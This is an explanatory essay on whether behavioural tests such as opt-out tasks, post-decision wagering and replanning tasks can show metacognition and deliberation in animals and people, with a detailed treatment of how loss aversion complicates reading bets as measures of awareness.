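# Whether behavioural tests of metacognition and deliberation can establish the mental states they are meant to measure

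## How do the tests work, and how is a mental state inferred from them?

Metacognition is monitoring or regulating one's own cognition, such as noticing that an answer one has just given may be wrong. Deliberation is using a model of how the world works to consider possible actions and their expected outcomes before choosing one. Psychologists look for both in adults, in children too young to describe their own thinking and in other animals, and researchers have recently applied the same tests to AI systems. Researchers cannot observe either state directly, so they infer metacognition from bets and refusals to answer, and deliberation from a subject's ability to find a new course of action when circumstances change. These inferences are disputed because simpler processes can often produce the same behaviour.

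The psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens divided metacognition into monitoring, which is keeping track of one's own thinking, and control, which is using that information to change what one does next. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of information seeking in an arctic fox, gives the example of a student revising for an exam. She judges how well she has learned the material (monitoring) and stops when she thinks she knows it well enough (control). An onlooker sees only that she closes the book. She may have judged that she knew enough, but she may also have grown bored, or the library may be closing. All behavioural tests of metacognition share this difficulty, because the researcher records control and has to infer the monitoring behind it.

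As an example of deliberation, suppose a commuter hears on the radio that the bridge on her usual route is closed. She is acting from habit if she drives towards it anyway, but she has deliberated if she considers the other roads she knows, works out that the ring road will get her to work by nine, and takes it. Learning theorists draw the contrast more exactly, between model-free learning, which stores the value of actions based on past reward without predicting their outcomes, and model-based planning, which computes that value at the moment of choice from a learned model of what leads to what.

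Planning takes time, so a pause before a choice may be a sign of deliberation. Redish (2016), in *Vicarious trial and error*, describes rats that stop at a decision point and look back and forth as if deliberating. *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* reports that people moving through a virtual world also pause longer and turn further when an offer is hard to accept or refuse. But a pause alone is weak evidence of deliberation, since an animal caught between two equally strong habits might also pause.

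### One trial of each test

Researchers who study human metacognition usually ask people to report on their mental states, as Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) note in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*. Monkeys and infants cannot give such reports, so researchers needed tasks in which the subject makes a choice instead. Even people who can talk may be unable to report what they can do. Seed, Clayton and colleagues, in *Planning, Memory, and Decision Making*, describe the amnesic patient HM, who learned to write in mirror image but did not know that he could, so asking him would not have revealed the skill. A wordless task also lets researchers give a person and a macaque the same problem and compare the results.

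In an opt-out task, the subject may decline a trial. Smith, Zakrzewski and Church (2015), in *Formal models in animal-metacognition research*, describe a macaque looking at a box on a screen with white pixels lit at random. The pixels have 60 levels of density, and the correct response is "sparse" for the 30 sparsest and "dense" for the 30 densest. The macaque gets food for a correct answer and a timeout, during which no trial appears, for a wrong one. A third response brings up the next trial, with no food or feedback. Over about 3,000 trials, the macaque used this third response most often around levels 30 and 31, where sparse turns into dense and mistakes are most common. People often show the same pattern and say that conscious uncertainty prompts them to decline.

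Another version tests memory. A monkey sees an image, then waits long enough to forget it on many trials. Before any test images appear, it chooses whether to take the test. Declining earns a poor food, a correct match earns a preferred one, and an error earns nothing. On some trials the experimenter withholds the choice and the monkey has to take the test. If monkeys declined at random, they would do equally well on chosen and forced tests. Seed and colleagues report that they do better on the tests they choose.

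In post-decision wagering, the subject answers first and then bets a high or low amount on having been right. In one such trial, a monkey touches the line it judges to be the longest of nine, then picks one of two symbols. The high-stakes symbol brings a large gain if the answer was right and a large loss if it was wrong, while the other guarantees a small reward. Monkeys bet more after correct answers than after errors and carry this pattern over to new tasks, although the size of the stakes can itself change how a subject bets.

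In a replanning task, the experimenter changes something after the subject has learned the task. For example, a rat learns to press a left lever for grain and a right lever for sugar water. The experimenter then moves it to a different cage and lets it eat grain until it wants no more. When the rat returns to the levers, both dispensers are empty, so it can't learn anything new from what they deliver. Its stored value for the left lever dates from when it was hungry for grain. If it turns to the right lever at once, it appears to have combined its knowledge of what each lever delivers with what that outcome is worth now. Seed and colleagues, following the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, give this as one of two criteria for goal-directed behaviour. The other is that the animal can change its behaviour or stop when the link between action and outcome changes, as when pressing no longer produces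 food. In maze versions, the experimenter blocks a familiar path or opens a new one. Animals acting from habit fail such tests, and long overtraining can turn a goal-directed action into a habit. An animal can adapt to some of these changes without searching through possible actions, by using a successor representation (a stored prediction of which states will follow the present one).

### Four claims that a pass might support

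If the macaque passes the test, the weakest conclusion is that its behaviour is adaptive, because it avoids timeouts and earns more food by declining hard trials. The trial records are enough to establish this.

A stronger claim is that the behaviour is guided by a confidence signal, an internal quantity that varies with the probability that the animal's answer is correct. The pixel task is weak evidence for this claim because the density that makes a trial hard is visible on the screen, and the monkey could learn to avoid middling densities as it might learn to avoid a bitter fruit. Seed and colleagues distinguish such public cues from private ones, such as the strength of a memory, which are available only to the subject. The memory task provides better evidence of a private cue, since the monkey declines before the test images appear. The distinction is not always clear, however. *Chimpanzees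 (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* points out that an animal wavering between two options feels its own movement, which is private, while anyone watching can see it.

The third claim is that the agent represents its own mental state as a mental state, as when it thinks that it does not remember something. Philosophers call this metarepresentation. The alternative is a first-order process, which responds to the world, to a stimulus or to past reward, without representing the agent's own mind. Evidence of an internal signal does not show which of the two is responsible. The philosopher Peter Carruthers suggests that a monkey that searches for an answer to the question "what was on the screen?" and finds none may feel anxious about the test and decline it for that reason. The anxiety is internal and tracks the risk of error, but the monkey need not be thinking about its memory.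 The psychologist Josef Perner describes the difficulty as distinguishing being in a state from knowing that one is in it. *Submetacognition* (2026) goes further and argues that flexible behaviour rarely, perhaps never, requires an agent to represent its own mental states, because access to its own behaviour is enough.

The last claim is that the agent is conscious of the state. People can process information without being able to report it. In masking experiments, a second image follows the target so quickly that viewers cannot say what the target was, yet the target still influences a later task. If perception can work this way, there is no obvious reason why a representation of one's own uncertainty could not. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* lists metacognition among the markers researchers use to look for consciousness in animals, and describes the link between metacognition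 and consciousness as actively disputed.

Evidence that an animal responds to an internal signal is not yet evidence that it represents its own uncertainty, though the two claims are easily confused. Fitch (2019), in *Animal cognition and the evolution of human language*, describes monkeys that learned to use a "don't know" response when judging colours and then immediately used it appropriately when judging areas. He concludes that they represent their own uncertainty. The result is strong evidence that the response was not tied to particular colours. But a monkey that merely felt anxious about hard colour judgements would also feel anxious about hard area judgements, and would transfer the response just as quickly. The experiment therefore supports only the claim about an internal signal.

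The study of deliberation has the same gaps. A lost honeybee that recognises a landmark can work out the direction and distance to its hive and fly home by a route it has never taken. Seed and colleagues accept that this is more than a conditioned response and that the bee relies on an internal map, but they doubt that it represents its own flight as the cause of its getting home.

### Weighing a pass

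A useful way to infer a mental state from a test result is to compare likelihoods, meaning the probability of that result if each hypothesis were true. Passing a test supports self-monitoring over a rival explanation only to the extent that self-monitoring makes a pass more probable than the rival does.

In an invented example, an animal that monitors itself passes a test with probability 0.9, and an animal relying on a first-order process passes with probability 0.6. Before the test, the two hypotheses look equally probable. If 100 animals of each kind took the test, we would expect 90 self-monitors and 60 of the others to pass, so 90 of the 150 passes would come from self-monitors. A pass therefore raises the probability of self-monitoring only from 50 per cent to 60 per cent, though training the animal may have taken months.

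Suppose the researcher then adds a control that cuts the first-order animal's chance of passing from 0.6 to 0.15 and leaves the self-monitor's chance unchanged. Smith and colleagues describe one measure with this purpose, which is to withhold all rewards and timeouts until the end of a block of trials, so that the animal can hardly connect a particular penalty with a particular stimulus. Ninety self-monitors still pass, but only 15 first-order animals do, so self-monitors make up about 86 per cent of the animals that pass. The whole gain comes from making the test harder to pass without self-monitoring.

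The conclusion also depends on how likely self-monitoring seemed before the test. A sceptic who gave it a 10 per cent chance would end at 40 per cent after the same controlled test, so she and her more generous colleague can agree on every detail of the experiment and still disagree about the monkey. Repeating the identical test would not resolve the disagreement, because a monkey that passed by avoiding middling densities would pass again the same way. Subias and colleagues recommend giving a species several kinds of task, each designed to test a different rival explanation, though they warn that an animal may also use a different strategy on each.

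The arithmetic shows why the four claims must be kept separate. If an animal that represents its own uncertainty and one that merely has a confidence signal and acts on it would both pass the controlled test with probability 0.9, a pass does not change the odds between them. More passes would not change the odds either, so the test has no bearing on metarepresentation, even though it was very informative about first-order responses to density.

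In real cases nobody knows the probabilities. The chance that an animal would pass by using a "first-order process" is undefined until someone specifies the process and what it would lead the animal to do. Subias and colleagues therefore suggest building computational models of metacognitive processes and comparing their predictions with animals' behaviour across tasks.

### Why failure is ambiguous too

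In the invented figures, 10 of 100 self-monitors fail the controlled test, compared with 85 of 100 others, so a failure would lower the probability of self-monitoring from 50 per cent to about 11. This result assumes that self-monitors nearly always pass. If half of them failed for reasons unrelated to self-monitoring, a failure would lower the probability only to about 37 per cent.

Payoffs are one such reason. According to Seed and colleagues, the reward for declining in an opt-out task must lie between what the subject can expect when it knows the answer and what it can expect when it does not. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a right one earns four pellets and a wrong one none. An animal that knows the answer gets four pellets, and one that guesses gets two on average. If declining earns one pellet, guessing is always better, so even an animal that recognises perfectly when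 it does not know should never decline, and the researcher will record a failure. If declining earns three pellets, the animal should decline whenever the chance that it knows the answer is below one half. This assumes that it is trying to maximise its average reward. A starving animal that needs four pellets to survive the night should take every test, whatever it knows.

Subjects may also fail because they lack motivation or misunderstand what the extra response does. In replanning tasks, a subject can even fail because it understands how its action works. For example, an animal that rakes in food with a stick may grasp that the stick works by touching the food and dragging it. If the experimenter then rigs the apparatus so that pushing the food away brings it closer, an animal that had only noticed that moving the stick somehow produces food might adapt sooner. For this kind of reason,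 Dickinson has proposed that adapting to a changed link between action and outcome should count towards goal-directed status but not be required for it. *Undecidability and opacity of metacognition in animals and humans* argues more generally that unreliable explicit and implicit components of a mind can mask a real metacognitive ability from an observer and even from the agent.

### Construct validity

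Psychologists discuss these problems under the heading of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property that its users say it measures. A test can give consistent results without being valid in this sense. If a macaque declines the same trials every week, for example, the test may be measuring its dislike of intermediate densities rather than its uncertainty.

Rahnev (2024) observes that researchers have mostly assumed the validity and other properties of the common measures of metacognitive ability without establishing them, and assesses 17 such measures. Among other things, he asks whether a score depends on how good the subject is at the task itself. Ideally it should not, since a person with poor eyesight can still know when she is guessing. Rahnev (2025) adds that the field has largely ignored precision, that is, whether anything besides the intended property affects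 the measure.

Researchers can check the validity of an animal test by changing something that should affect behaviour under one explanation but not another. Seed and colleagues propose manipulating mood. If anxiety drives opting out, animals should opt out less than usual when in a good mood and more when in a bad one. There is no reason to expect either effect if metarepresentation explains the behaviour.

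### Morgan's canon and the default explanation

When two explanations fit the same behaviour, comparative psychologists traditionally choose between them using a rule that Conwy Lloyd Morgan set down in 1894. Under this rule, they should not credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain what it did. *Anti-anthropomorphism and Its Limits* traces the rule to a reaction against Charles Darwin and George Romanes, who used many anecdotes and held that human and animal minds are continuous. Morgan did not intend to ban explanations in terms of higher processes outright, and in a 1903 version, reproduced in *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists*, he allowed them where there is independent evidence that the animal has those processes.

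*The hidden side of animal cognition research* reports a survey of animal cognition researchers in which over 70 per cent somewhat or strongly agreed that the canon is important in interpreting experiments. Their written comments showed less agreement, and many who defended the canon were defending a related principle instead, such as a preference for simple explanations.

In current practice the "lower" process is usually associative learning, in which an animal forms links between stimuli, responses and rewards. Buckner (2011), in *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and ‘Mere Association’*, describes how association became the null hypothesis, which researchers must exclude before they can legitimately offer a cognitive explanation. He does not think simplicity justifies this practice, because its defenders rarely say how they measure simplicity. The macaque experiment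 with the pixel screen supports his view. Smith and colleagues fitted an associative model and a metacognitive model to the animal's choices, and each had two adjustable parameters, so neither was simpler by that measure.

Buckner offers a better defence. Associative learning is found nearly everywhere in the animal kingdom. Researchers have found basic conditioning in sea slugs, fruit flies and even rat spinal cords disconnected from the brain. Cognition is presumably rarer, so it makes sense to check for association first. In the earlier arithmetic, this is an argument about starting probabilities, and it is reasonable but limited. Macaques can certainly learn by association, but that doesn't show that association produced this particular pattern of refusals, and evidence can outweigh any starting probability short of certainty.

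Buckner also borrows a definition from the philosopher Elliott Sober, on which one mechanism is higher than another if it makes possible everything the other does and more. Morgan's canon then becomes advice to test the animal in a situation where the extra abilities should show, and to count their absence as evidence against the higher mechanism, though the animal may also fail for the other reasons described above. If the animal does show the extra abilities, the canon, read this way, gives no reason to prefer the lower explanation.

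It becomes a problem when critics require researchers to rule out every conceivable associative explanation. Crystal and Foote, in *Metacognition in animals*, report wide agreement that researchers have not demonstrated metacognition if an alternative explains the data. Fitch complains that, in practice, researchers must reject all possible associative explanations, however complex, before they may attribute mental representations to an animal. Smith and colleagues describe editors and reviewers who recommended rejecting papers because an associative model fitted the results.

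Such a demand is biased against self-monitoring. A sufficiently ingenious critic can always devise, after the fact, an associative account on which the observed result was certain. Suppose one gives self-monitoring a starting probability of 50 per cent, ordinary first-order processes 49 per cent and a tailor-made associative account 1 per cent. After a pass on the controlled test, self-monitoring rises to about 84 per cent and the tailor-made account to about 2. That account has not been refuted, but it is still very improbable. Someone who insists that it be refuted before accepting self-monitoring has in effect given self-monitoring a starting probability close to zero. Mercado (2016), in *Interpretations without justification*, notes that several philosophers now reject the canon altogether as a basis for choosing between explanations.

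Subias and colleagues point out that humans may rely on external cues when they judge their own knowledge. It is therefore odd to rule out metacognition in a monkey whenever an external cue is present, since people would struggle to meet the same standard.

The associative controls are still useful, and researchers sympathetic to animal metacognition have used them to improve their own tests. *The comparative study of metacognition* (2008) accepts that claims of animal metacognition carry a heavy burden of proof, and warns that directly rewarding the uncertainty response invites a simpler explanation. Carruthers, in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, endorses the criticism of associative explanations of the primate results and agrees that an obsessive focus on them holds the subject back, but he also argues that no one has yet shown that these animals represent their own mental states. These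 positions are compatible because a monkey may have learned more than a set of conditioned responses and still have no thoughts about its own mind.

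## What does a bet reveal about what a person knows they know?

It is easiest to check what a bet measures in people, because they can describe their own minds. In 2007 Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey proposed post-decision wagering as an objective measure of awareness. They reasoned that someone who answers well but fails to bet on her good answers does not know that they are good. They applied the method to three tasks in which people seem to know more than they can say.

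Persaud, McLeod and Cowey first tested GY, a man with damage to his visual cortex who reports no vision in the right half of his visual field. GY has blindsight, the ability to discriminate things accurately without being aware of seeing them. Persaud (2009), in *Post-decision wagering*, describes how GY bet one or two units on each visual judgement he made. He was right more often than chance would predict, but he did not consistently bet high when he was right. Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, report that he bet high after only 48 per cent of his correct answers about the blind field. Persaud, McLeod and Cowey took this to be no better than betting at random, and concluded that GY was unaware of being right. Betting low on correct answers can greatly reduce winnings. Someone who is right on 70 trials out of 100 would earn 80 units by always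 betting two, but only 40 by always betting one.

The second task used an artificial grammar. Participants memorised strings of letters such as XMTVR, and the experimenters then told them that the strings followed a complicated set of rules. The participants judged whether new strings followed the rules and bet £1 or £2 on each judgement. They did better than chance, but too often bet only £1 on correct answers.

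The third was the Iowa gambling task, in which people draw cards from four decks and gradually learn which decks pay best. Antoine Bechara and colleagues had asked participants open-ended questions and concluded that they chose well before they knew which strategy was good. Tiago Maia and James McClelland had asked more quantitative questions and concluded that participants did know. Persaud, McLeod and Cowey found that people choosing from the good decks did not bet high on their choices. Persaud explains the earlier disagreement by arguing that questions can change the state they are meant to measure, so a participant who has to rate each deck may work out something she would not otherwise have noticed.

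### The case for betting over asking

Persaud gives two main reasons for preferring bets to verbal reports. First, people may not report what they know because they are unsure of it, embarrassed or unable to put it into words, and money gives them a reason to show it. Second, people interpret questions differently. One person's eight out of ten may be another's six, and "did you see it?" is hard to answer about a faint flash. A participant in a wagering experiment only has to understand how to place a bet.

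Whether a researcher finds awareness can depend on the questioning. In 1911 Édouard Claparède described an amnesic patient whom he had pricked with a pin hidden in his hand. She later withdrew her hand whenever she saw him, but denied any memory of the pin. When he kept asking why, she replied that "you never know who might have a pin in his hand". A researcher would have recorded some awareness only by continuing to question her after the denial.

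Koch adds in *Betting on Consciousness* that forcing people to examine their own consciousness disturbs what the researcher wants to measure, and that betting is a subtler method. In a commentary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Wagering vs. lab introspection* (2007), he and Kerstin Preuschoff also argued that people find betting more natural and intuitive than introspection.

Economic reasoning also seems to give a low bet a definite meaning that a rating, such as a three on a seven-point scale, lacks. A participant who wants money and thinks she is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong should bet high, so a low bet would mean that she believes she is guessing.

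### The payoff problem

We can check the argument with algebra. Let H be the high stake, L the low stake and p the probability the participant assigns to her answer being right. She wins her stake if she is right and loses it if she is wrong, so her expected gain is pH − (1 − p)H, or H(2p − 1), from the high bet and L(2p − 1) from the low bet. The high bet's expected gain is larger by (H − L)(2p − 1), which is positive whenever p is above 0.5.

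But at p = 0.5 both bets have an expected gain of zero, so someone who believes she is guessing has no financial reason to bet low, as Persaud acknowledges. On a task with two possible answers, a participant can therefore bet high every time, losing nothing on average when she is guessing and gaining when she is not. According to *Measuring consciousness* (Sandberg, Timmermans and colleagues, 2010), Colin Clifford, Ehsan Arabzadeh and Justin Harris pointed this out and noted that the strategy pays equally well whether or not the participant is aware of her knowledge. If everyone followed it, researchers could not use bets to learn anything about awareness.

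In practice, hardly anyone adopts this strategy. Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher reported that only 2 of more than 100 participants did, even when encouraged to bet high. This is a problem for the claim that betting is intuitive. It also means that the bets are informative only because people don't follow the economic reasoning that was supposed to make a low bet meaningful.

Schurger and Sher suggested that people bet low because they are loss averse, meaning that losing a sum matters more to them than winning it. Suppose losses weigh k times as much as gains. The high bet is then worth H[p − k(1 − p)] to the participant and the low bet L[p − k(1 − p)]. The high bet is better only if the part in brackets is positive, which means p must exceed k/(1 + k). If k is 2, the threshold is 0.67.

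Suppose a woman knows she is 60 per cent likely to be right and must bet either £1 or £2. The £2 bet would earn her 40p on average and the £1 bet 20p. But if losses count double for her, the £2 bet is worth 1.20 − 1.60 = −0.40 and the £1 bet −0.20, so she dislikes both and takes the smaller one. A researcher who reads low bets as a sign of ignorance will wrongly record that she did not know she was probably right.

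### GY's bets under this explanation

Clifford and colleagues asked whether GY's behaviour could have come from someone who based his answers and his bets on the same sensory evidence. They used signal detection theory, which treats the evidence on each trial as a quantity that varies randomly, with a higher average when a stimulus is present. The observer says "present" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Persaud reports that Clifford and colleagues' model could reproduce GY's bets.

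A hypothetical example shows how this is possible. Suppose a stimulus appears on half the trials and raises the average evidence by one standard deviation. An observer who says "present" whenever the evidence is above the midpoint between the two averages will be right 69 per cent of the time. The further the evidence is from the midpoint in either direction, the more likely he is to be right. If he bets high only when he is at least 72 per cent likely to be right (a k of about 2.6), he will bet high on about 48 per cent of his correct answers, the same proportion as GY. An ordinary dislike of losing is enough to explain this observer's bets, without any unconscious knowledge.

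Persaud replies that wagering never assumed that answers and bets draw on separate information. If GY used the same evidence for both, he used it well in his answers and badly in his bets, which Persaud thinks is hard to explain unless GY lacked awareness. But loss aversion does explain it. When the invented observer is 55 per cent sure that a stimulus is present, "present" is his best answer, because the two kinds of mistake are equally bad for him. Because he is averse to losses, however, he needs to be more than 55 per cent sure to bet high.

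The invented observer does not prove that GY was aware of anything. The observer bets high after about 25 per cent of his errors and 48 per cent of his correct answers, so his bets carry information about whether he is right. Someone with no idea when he was right would bet high equally often in both cases, but he could also bet high after 48 per cent of his correct answers, so that figure cannot distinguish him from the observer. Comparing it with 50 per cent is a mistake, because there is no reason to expect someone who knows nothing to bet high half the time, and he might never bet high at all.

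### What happens when the stakes change

Fleming and Dolan tested the effect of loss aversion directly by changing the stakes while keeping the perceptual task the same. Thirteen participants saw a four-letter string flash at one of four places on a screen, followed by a mask that made it hard to read. They decided whether the string was a word, then bet either 50p or a larger amount, which was £1, £2, £5 or £10 depending on the block of trials. The experimenters varied how long the string stayed visible. They counted one randomly chosen trial from each block towards payment, so that participants had a reason to take every bet seriously.

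Larger stakes made people less willing to bet high after correct answers, although their ability to tell words from non-words did not change. This happened even when the strings were easiest to see. A researcher using the share of high bets to measure awareness would have concluded that participants became less aware of the same words as the stakes rose.

A fixed loss weight cannot explain this result on its own, because the threshold k/(1 + k) does not depend on H. Fleming and Dolan's model therefore also allows the pain of losing to grow faster with the stake than the pleasure of winning. For example, suppose winning V pounds has a subjective value of V^0.8 and losing V pounds has a subjective value of −2V^0.9. If the low stake is 50p, the threshold for betting high is about 0.69 when the high stake is £1 and 0.72 when it is £10.

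A version of the model with a separate loss-aversion constant fitted the bets much better than one without it. Estimates of the constant ranged from 1.94 to 4.53 across participants, with a mean of 2.74. Under the simple formula, which ignores the curvature, the least loss-averse participant would need to be about 66 per cent sure before betting high, and the most loss-averse about 82 per cent. Two people with the same experience and the same confidence could therefore bet differently. The problem is worse when researchers compare patients with healthy volunteers, because brain damage may also change how people feel about losing money.

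One remedy is to measure how well high bets separate right answers from wrong ones, rather than how often people make them. Psychologists call this metacognitive sensitivity, and distinguish it from metacognitive bias, the overall tendency to express high confidence. In *Confidence in consciousness research*, Michel explains why the difference matters by imagining an experimenter who pays him $100 whenever he says that he is guessing. He would say it every time, but the payment would not change what he saw. Michel also warns against reading a single response literally, since people sometimes press the wrong key, or say "guess" because they have just said "confident" six times in a row. He thinks researchers should look for evidence of consciousness in the pattern of responses over many trials.

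This mostly solves the problem. Fleming and Dolan's model predicted that larger stakes would shift the bias and leave sensitivity nearly unchanged. The results broadly matched this, except for the strings that were hardest to see, where sensitivity fell from 0.91 in the £1 blocks to 0.50 in the £10 blocks. Perhaps the prospect of a large loss made it harder for people to monitor their own performance, though the experiment did not test this. The exception matters because researchers looking for unconscious perception usually work with stimuli that are very hard to see.

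### A bet with nothing to lose

If bets avoid the weaknesses of verbal reports, they should reveal at least as much knowledge. *Gambling on the unconscious* (Dienes and Seth, 2009) compared the two using the artificial grammar task. Forty students staked one or two sweets on each judgement, while another 30 said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree. "Guessing" meant they might as well have flipped a coin. The two groups were about equally accurate, at 65 and 67 per cent.

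Dienes and Seth used two criteria. People have some awareness of what they know if they are more accurate when they express high confidence than when they express low confidence. They also have some knowledge they are unaware of if they do better than chance when they say they are guessing. Both criteria were met in the same experiment, with both measures. Persaud, McLeod and Cowey's earlier results also show this mixture. In their grammar task, people were 8 percentage points more accurate on high bets than on low ones, so they were not wholly unaware of when they were right.

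The bets were no more sensitive than the verbal reports, and people expressed low confidence more often when betting. To measure risk aversion, Dienes and Seth also asked most participants how much they would pay for a one-in-ten chance of winning £10 or £100. Among those who bet, the more risk-averse participants appeared to have less conscious knowledge (a correlation of 0.52 in 30 people). Among the 20 participants who gave verbal reports and took the same test, the correlation was not significant. The samples are small, but the two correlations differed statistically significantly.

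Schurger and Sher had suggested that participants choose between betting on their answer and betting on chance, instead of between a high and a low stake. Dienes and Seth did this in their second experiment, using a gamble in which participants could win a sweet but not lose one. After judging a string, each of 30 new participants shuffled two cards, one of which was a winning card, and picked one face down. They then bet on either their judgement or the card.

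If a sweet is worth u to the participant, backing her own answer is worth pu and backing the card is worth 0.5u. Because u cancels out and neither option involves a loss, she should back her answer whenever p is above 0.5, however much she likes sweets or hates losing them. The woman who is 60 per cent sure now backs her answer.

| Measure | Share of low-confidence responses | Accuracy gap between high and low confidence | Detectable link with risk aversion |
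|---|---|---|---|
| Betting one or two sweets | 63% | 10.5 points | Yes |
| Saying "guess" or "sure" | 46% | 15.2 points | No |
| Loss-free gamble | 28% | 17 points | No |

People were still right 58 per cent of the time when they chose the card, and Dienes and Seth conclude that they had knowledge of which they were unaware. This is better evidence than above-chance accuracy on low bets, because neither fear of losing nor a private meaning of "guess" can easily explain it. But the instructions told participants to take the card if they felt it made no difference, and a person may not bother to distinguish a 55 per cent chance from an even one. Suppose she takes the card whenever her answer is between 50 and 66 per cent likely to be right, and these answers are spread evenly over that range. She will be right on 58 per cent of those trials, even though she always has a rough idea of her chances.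 The result shows that people failed to use some of what they knew, but it is less clear that they were unaware of it.

Loss aversion does not explain every mismatch between performance and betting. *The role of risk aversion in non-conscious decision making* measured each participant's risk aversion and used it to predict bets in a version of the Iowa gambling task. Risk aversion explained only part of the mismatch, and a person's risk aversion on the separate measure did not predict how cautious she was in the card game. These results leave open the possibility that people make good choices before they fully know why. They also mean that a researcher cannot simply measure risk aversion once, on a questionnaire, and subtract it from the bets.

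A more direct check would be to change the payoffs in the card game itself so that betting high is less risky. This should shorten the delay between choosing from the good decks and betting high on them if people already know the decks are good but are afraid of losing, but not if they don't yet know.

### Knowing one is right and seeing

Even with ideal payoffs, a bet might measure the wrong thing. Before his work with Dienes, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that a wager reflects a judgement about how reliable an experience or decision is, rather than the experience itself. He added that because conscious experience is subjective, no behavioural test could measure it directly, so researchers need a theory linking the behaviour to the experience.

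A person's bets may not match her conscious experience. Someone comparing two nearly equal lines in good light sees both perfectly clearly but may still have little confidence about which is longer, so her low bet doesn't indicate how vivid her experience is. A person might also learn to bet well without being aware of knowing anything. Dienes and Seth accept this possibility and point out that simple machine learning algorithms can learn to place advantageous bets without being conscious.

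Michel defends the use of confidence as an indicator of consciousness. On his account, unconscious perception feels to the person exactly like not perceiving. Someone in that position should be poor at telling her right answers from her wrong ones, so accurate answers combined with low metacognitive sensitivity are a reason to suspect that she did not consciously see the stimulus. This inference is reasonable for faint shapes, where uncertainty about an answer depends mainly on how much the person saw. It is much weaker for the two lines. Michel claims only that such procedures are valid indicators and usually accurate enough for practical and scientific purposes, not that a bet measures awareness directly.

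Sandberg and colleagues compared bets with a scale for rating the experience itself. They briefly showed 36 people a circle, square, diamond or triangle, followed by a mask, and asked them to identify the shape. One group of 12 then used the Perceptual Awareness Scale to rate how clearly they had seen it, from "no experience" to "a clear experience". Another group rated their confidence in their answers, and the third bet an imaginary €5, €10, €15 or €20 on being right.

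Chance performance on this task is 25 per cent. People were right 28 per cent of the time when they gave the lowest clarity rating, 37 per cent when they gave the lowest confidence rating, and 42 per cent when they placed the lowest bet. Clarity ratings also predicted correct answers best. Each step up the clarity scale multiplied the odds of being right by about 6.3, compared with about 3.8 for confidence and 3.9 for bets. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the clarity scale captures the most conscious processing. They think people who are asked to bet mostly treat the task as gambling.

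The payoffs may be another reason bets performed poorly. With four shapes, a pure guess is right 25 per cent of the time, but an even-money bet breaks even only when the chance of being right is 50 per cent. A participant who knows she has a 45 per cent chance, nearly twice the guessing rate, expects to lose money on any bet and should choose the lowest, €5. The 42 per cent accuracy on the lowest bet might therefore come from people who know they are doing better than chance. Once the chance of being right passes 50 per cent, €20 has the highest expected return, which may be why participants rarely used the two middle bets.

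The clarity scale has a different weakness. Someone who notices a flicker but no shape can truthfully report a vague experience, even though she did not see a square. She is then counted as aware of something, though not necessarily of what she was asked to identify. Very few stimuli will be left in the "no experience" category, and they will be the ones people saw least of, so people will do badly on them. The scale is therefore more useful for finding out whether a person experienced anything at all than whether she knew that her answer was right.

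### Betting before a memory test

A recent experiment is more favourable to betting. Nagamura and Onishi (2025), in *Implicit manifestation of prospective metacognition in betting choices enhances its efficiency*, studied judgements made before a memory test. Their 204 online participants heard a sequence of seven tones and, three seconds later, said whether a second sequence matched it. Before hearing the second sequence, 100 participants said whether they remembered the first. The other 104 chose between a safe option, which earned one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error, and a risky option, which earned two points for a correct answer and lost one for an error.

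The safe option is worth p points on average and the risky one 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, so the risky option is better when p is above 0.5. If losing a point matters k times as much as gaining one, the threshold is again k/(1 + k). The design therefore still has the payoff problem, though losing a point probably hurts less than losing £10.

The two groups remembered the tones equally well, but the betting group had higher metacognitive efficiency. This measure compares how well people's judgements separate their right answers from their wrong ones with how well they could do so given their performance on the task. The betting group kept this advantage when both groups used the same confidence rating after answering. Nagamura and Onishi suggest that putting confidence into words may add a step and therefore more error (other researchers have found that a mentally demanding second task can affect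 explicit reports). Nagamura and Onishi also suggest that the wish to avoid losses made people assess their memories more carefully. If so, loss aversion could distort the threshold for a high bet while also improving the judgement behind it.

The experiment does not settle which explanation is right, and there are others. One group reported whether they remembered the first sequence, while the other bet on whether they would get the comparison right. A participant who remembered the sequence well but expected the comparison to be hard could honestly say "I remember" and sensibly choose the safe option. The bets would then predict success better simply because they were about success. The groups also received different feedback, with one learning whether they were right and the other how many points they had won. The estimate of the difference between the groups was also imprecise.

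Nagamura and Onishi told participants not to stick to one option within a session, and excluded anyone who gave the same response throughout the easy or the hard trials. They had a good practical reason, since identical responses can't show whether someone can tell her right answers from her wrong ones. But average accuracy was 70 per cent on the easy trials and 60 per cent on the hard ones, so always taking the risky option was a sensible way to earn points. The instruction helped make the bets informative by discouraging this strategy.

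### What a well-designed wager can show

A researcher can combine the remedies proposed for the payoff problem by using a loss-free gamble, collecting many trials and comparing the bets people make when they are right with those they make when they are wrong, instead of counting high bets. If a participant backs her correct answers more often than her errors, and the difference is not due to some trials being visibly easier than others, she has a confidence signal and can use it. This conclusion doesn't depend on her being indifferent to losses. Using the signal doesn't require her to think about her own mind, because in the signal-detection model the same sensory evidence produces both the answer and the bet.

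Loss-free gambles can also measure how confident someone is. Dienes and Seth suggest varying the mixture of cards, for example by offering two winning cards and one losing card. A woman who would rather bet on her own answer than on an even chance, but would rather take a two-in-three chance than bet on her answer, has placed her confidence between 50 and 67 per cent. The researcher no longer has to guess what she means by "fairly sure". She may still misunderstand chance, or prefer to rely on her own skill, so researchers need to check the method on gambles with known odds.

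Failures to bet well are harder to interpret, but it helps to compare the same person's bets under different conditions, which Persaud recommends because people value money differently. GY, for instance, could bet on stimuli in his sighted field that were faint enough that he identified them no more accurately than those in his blind field. He would dislike losing equally in both, so if his bets tracked his accuracy in one field but not the other, a general reluctance to bet could not explain the difference.

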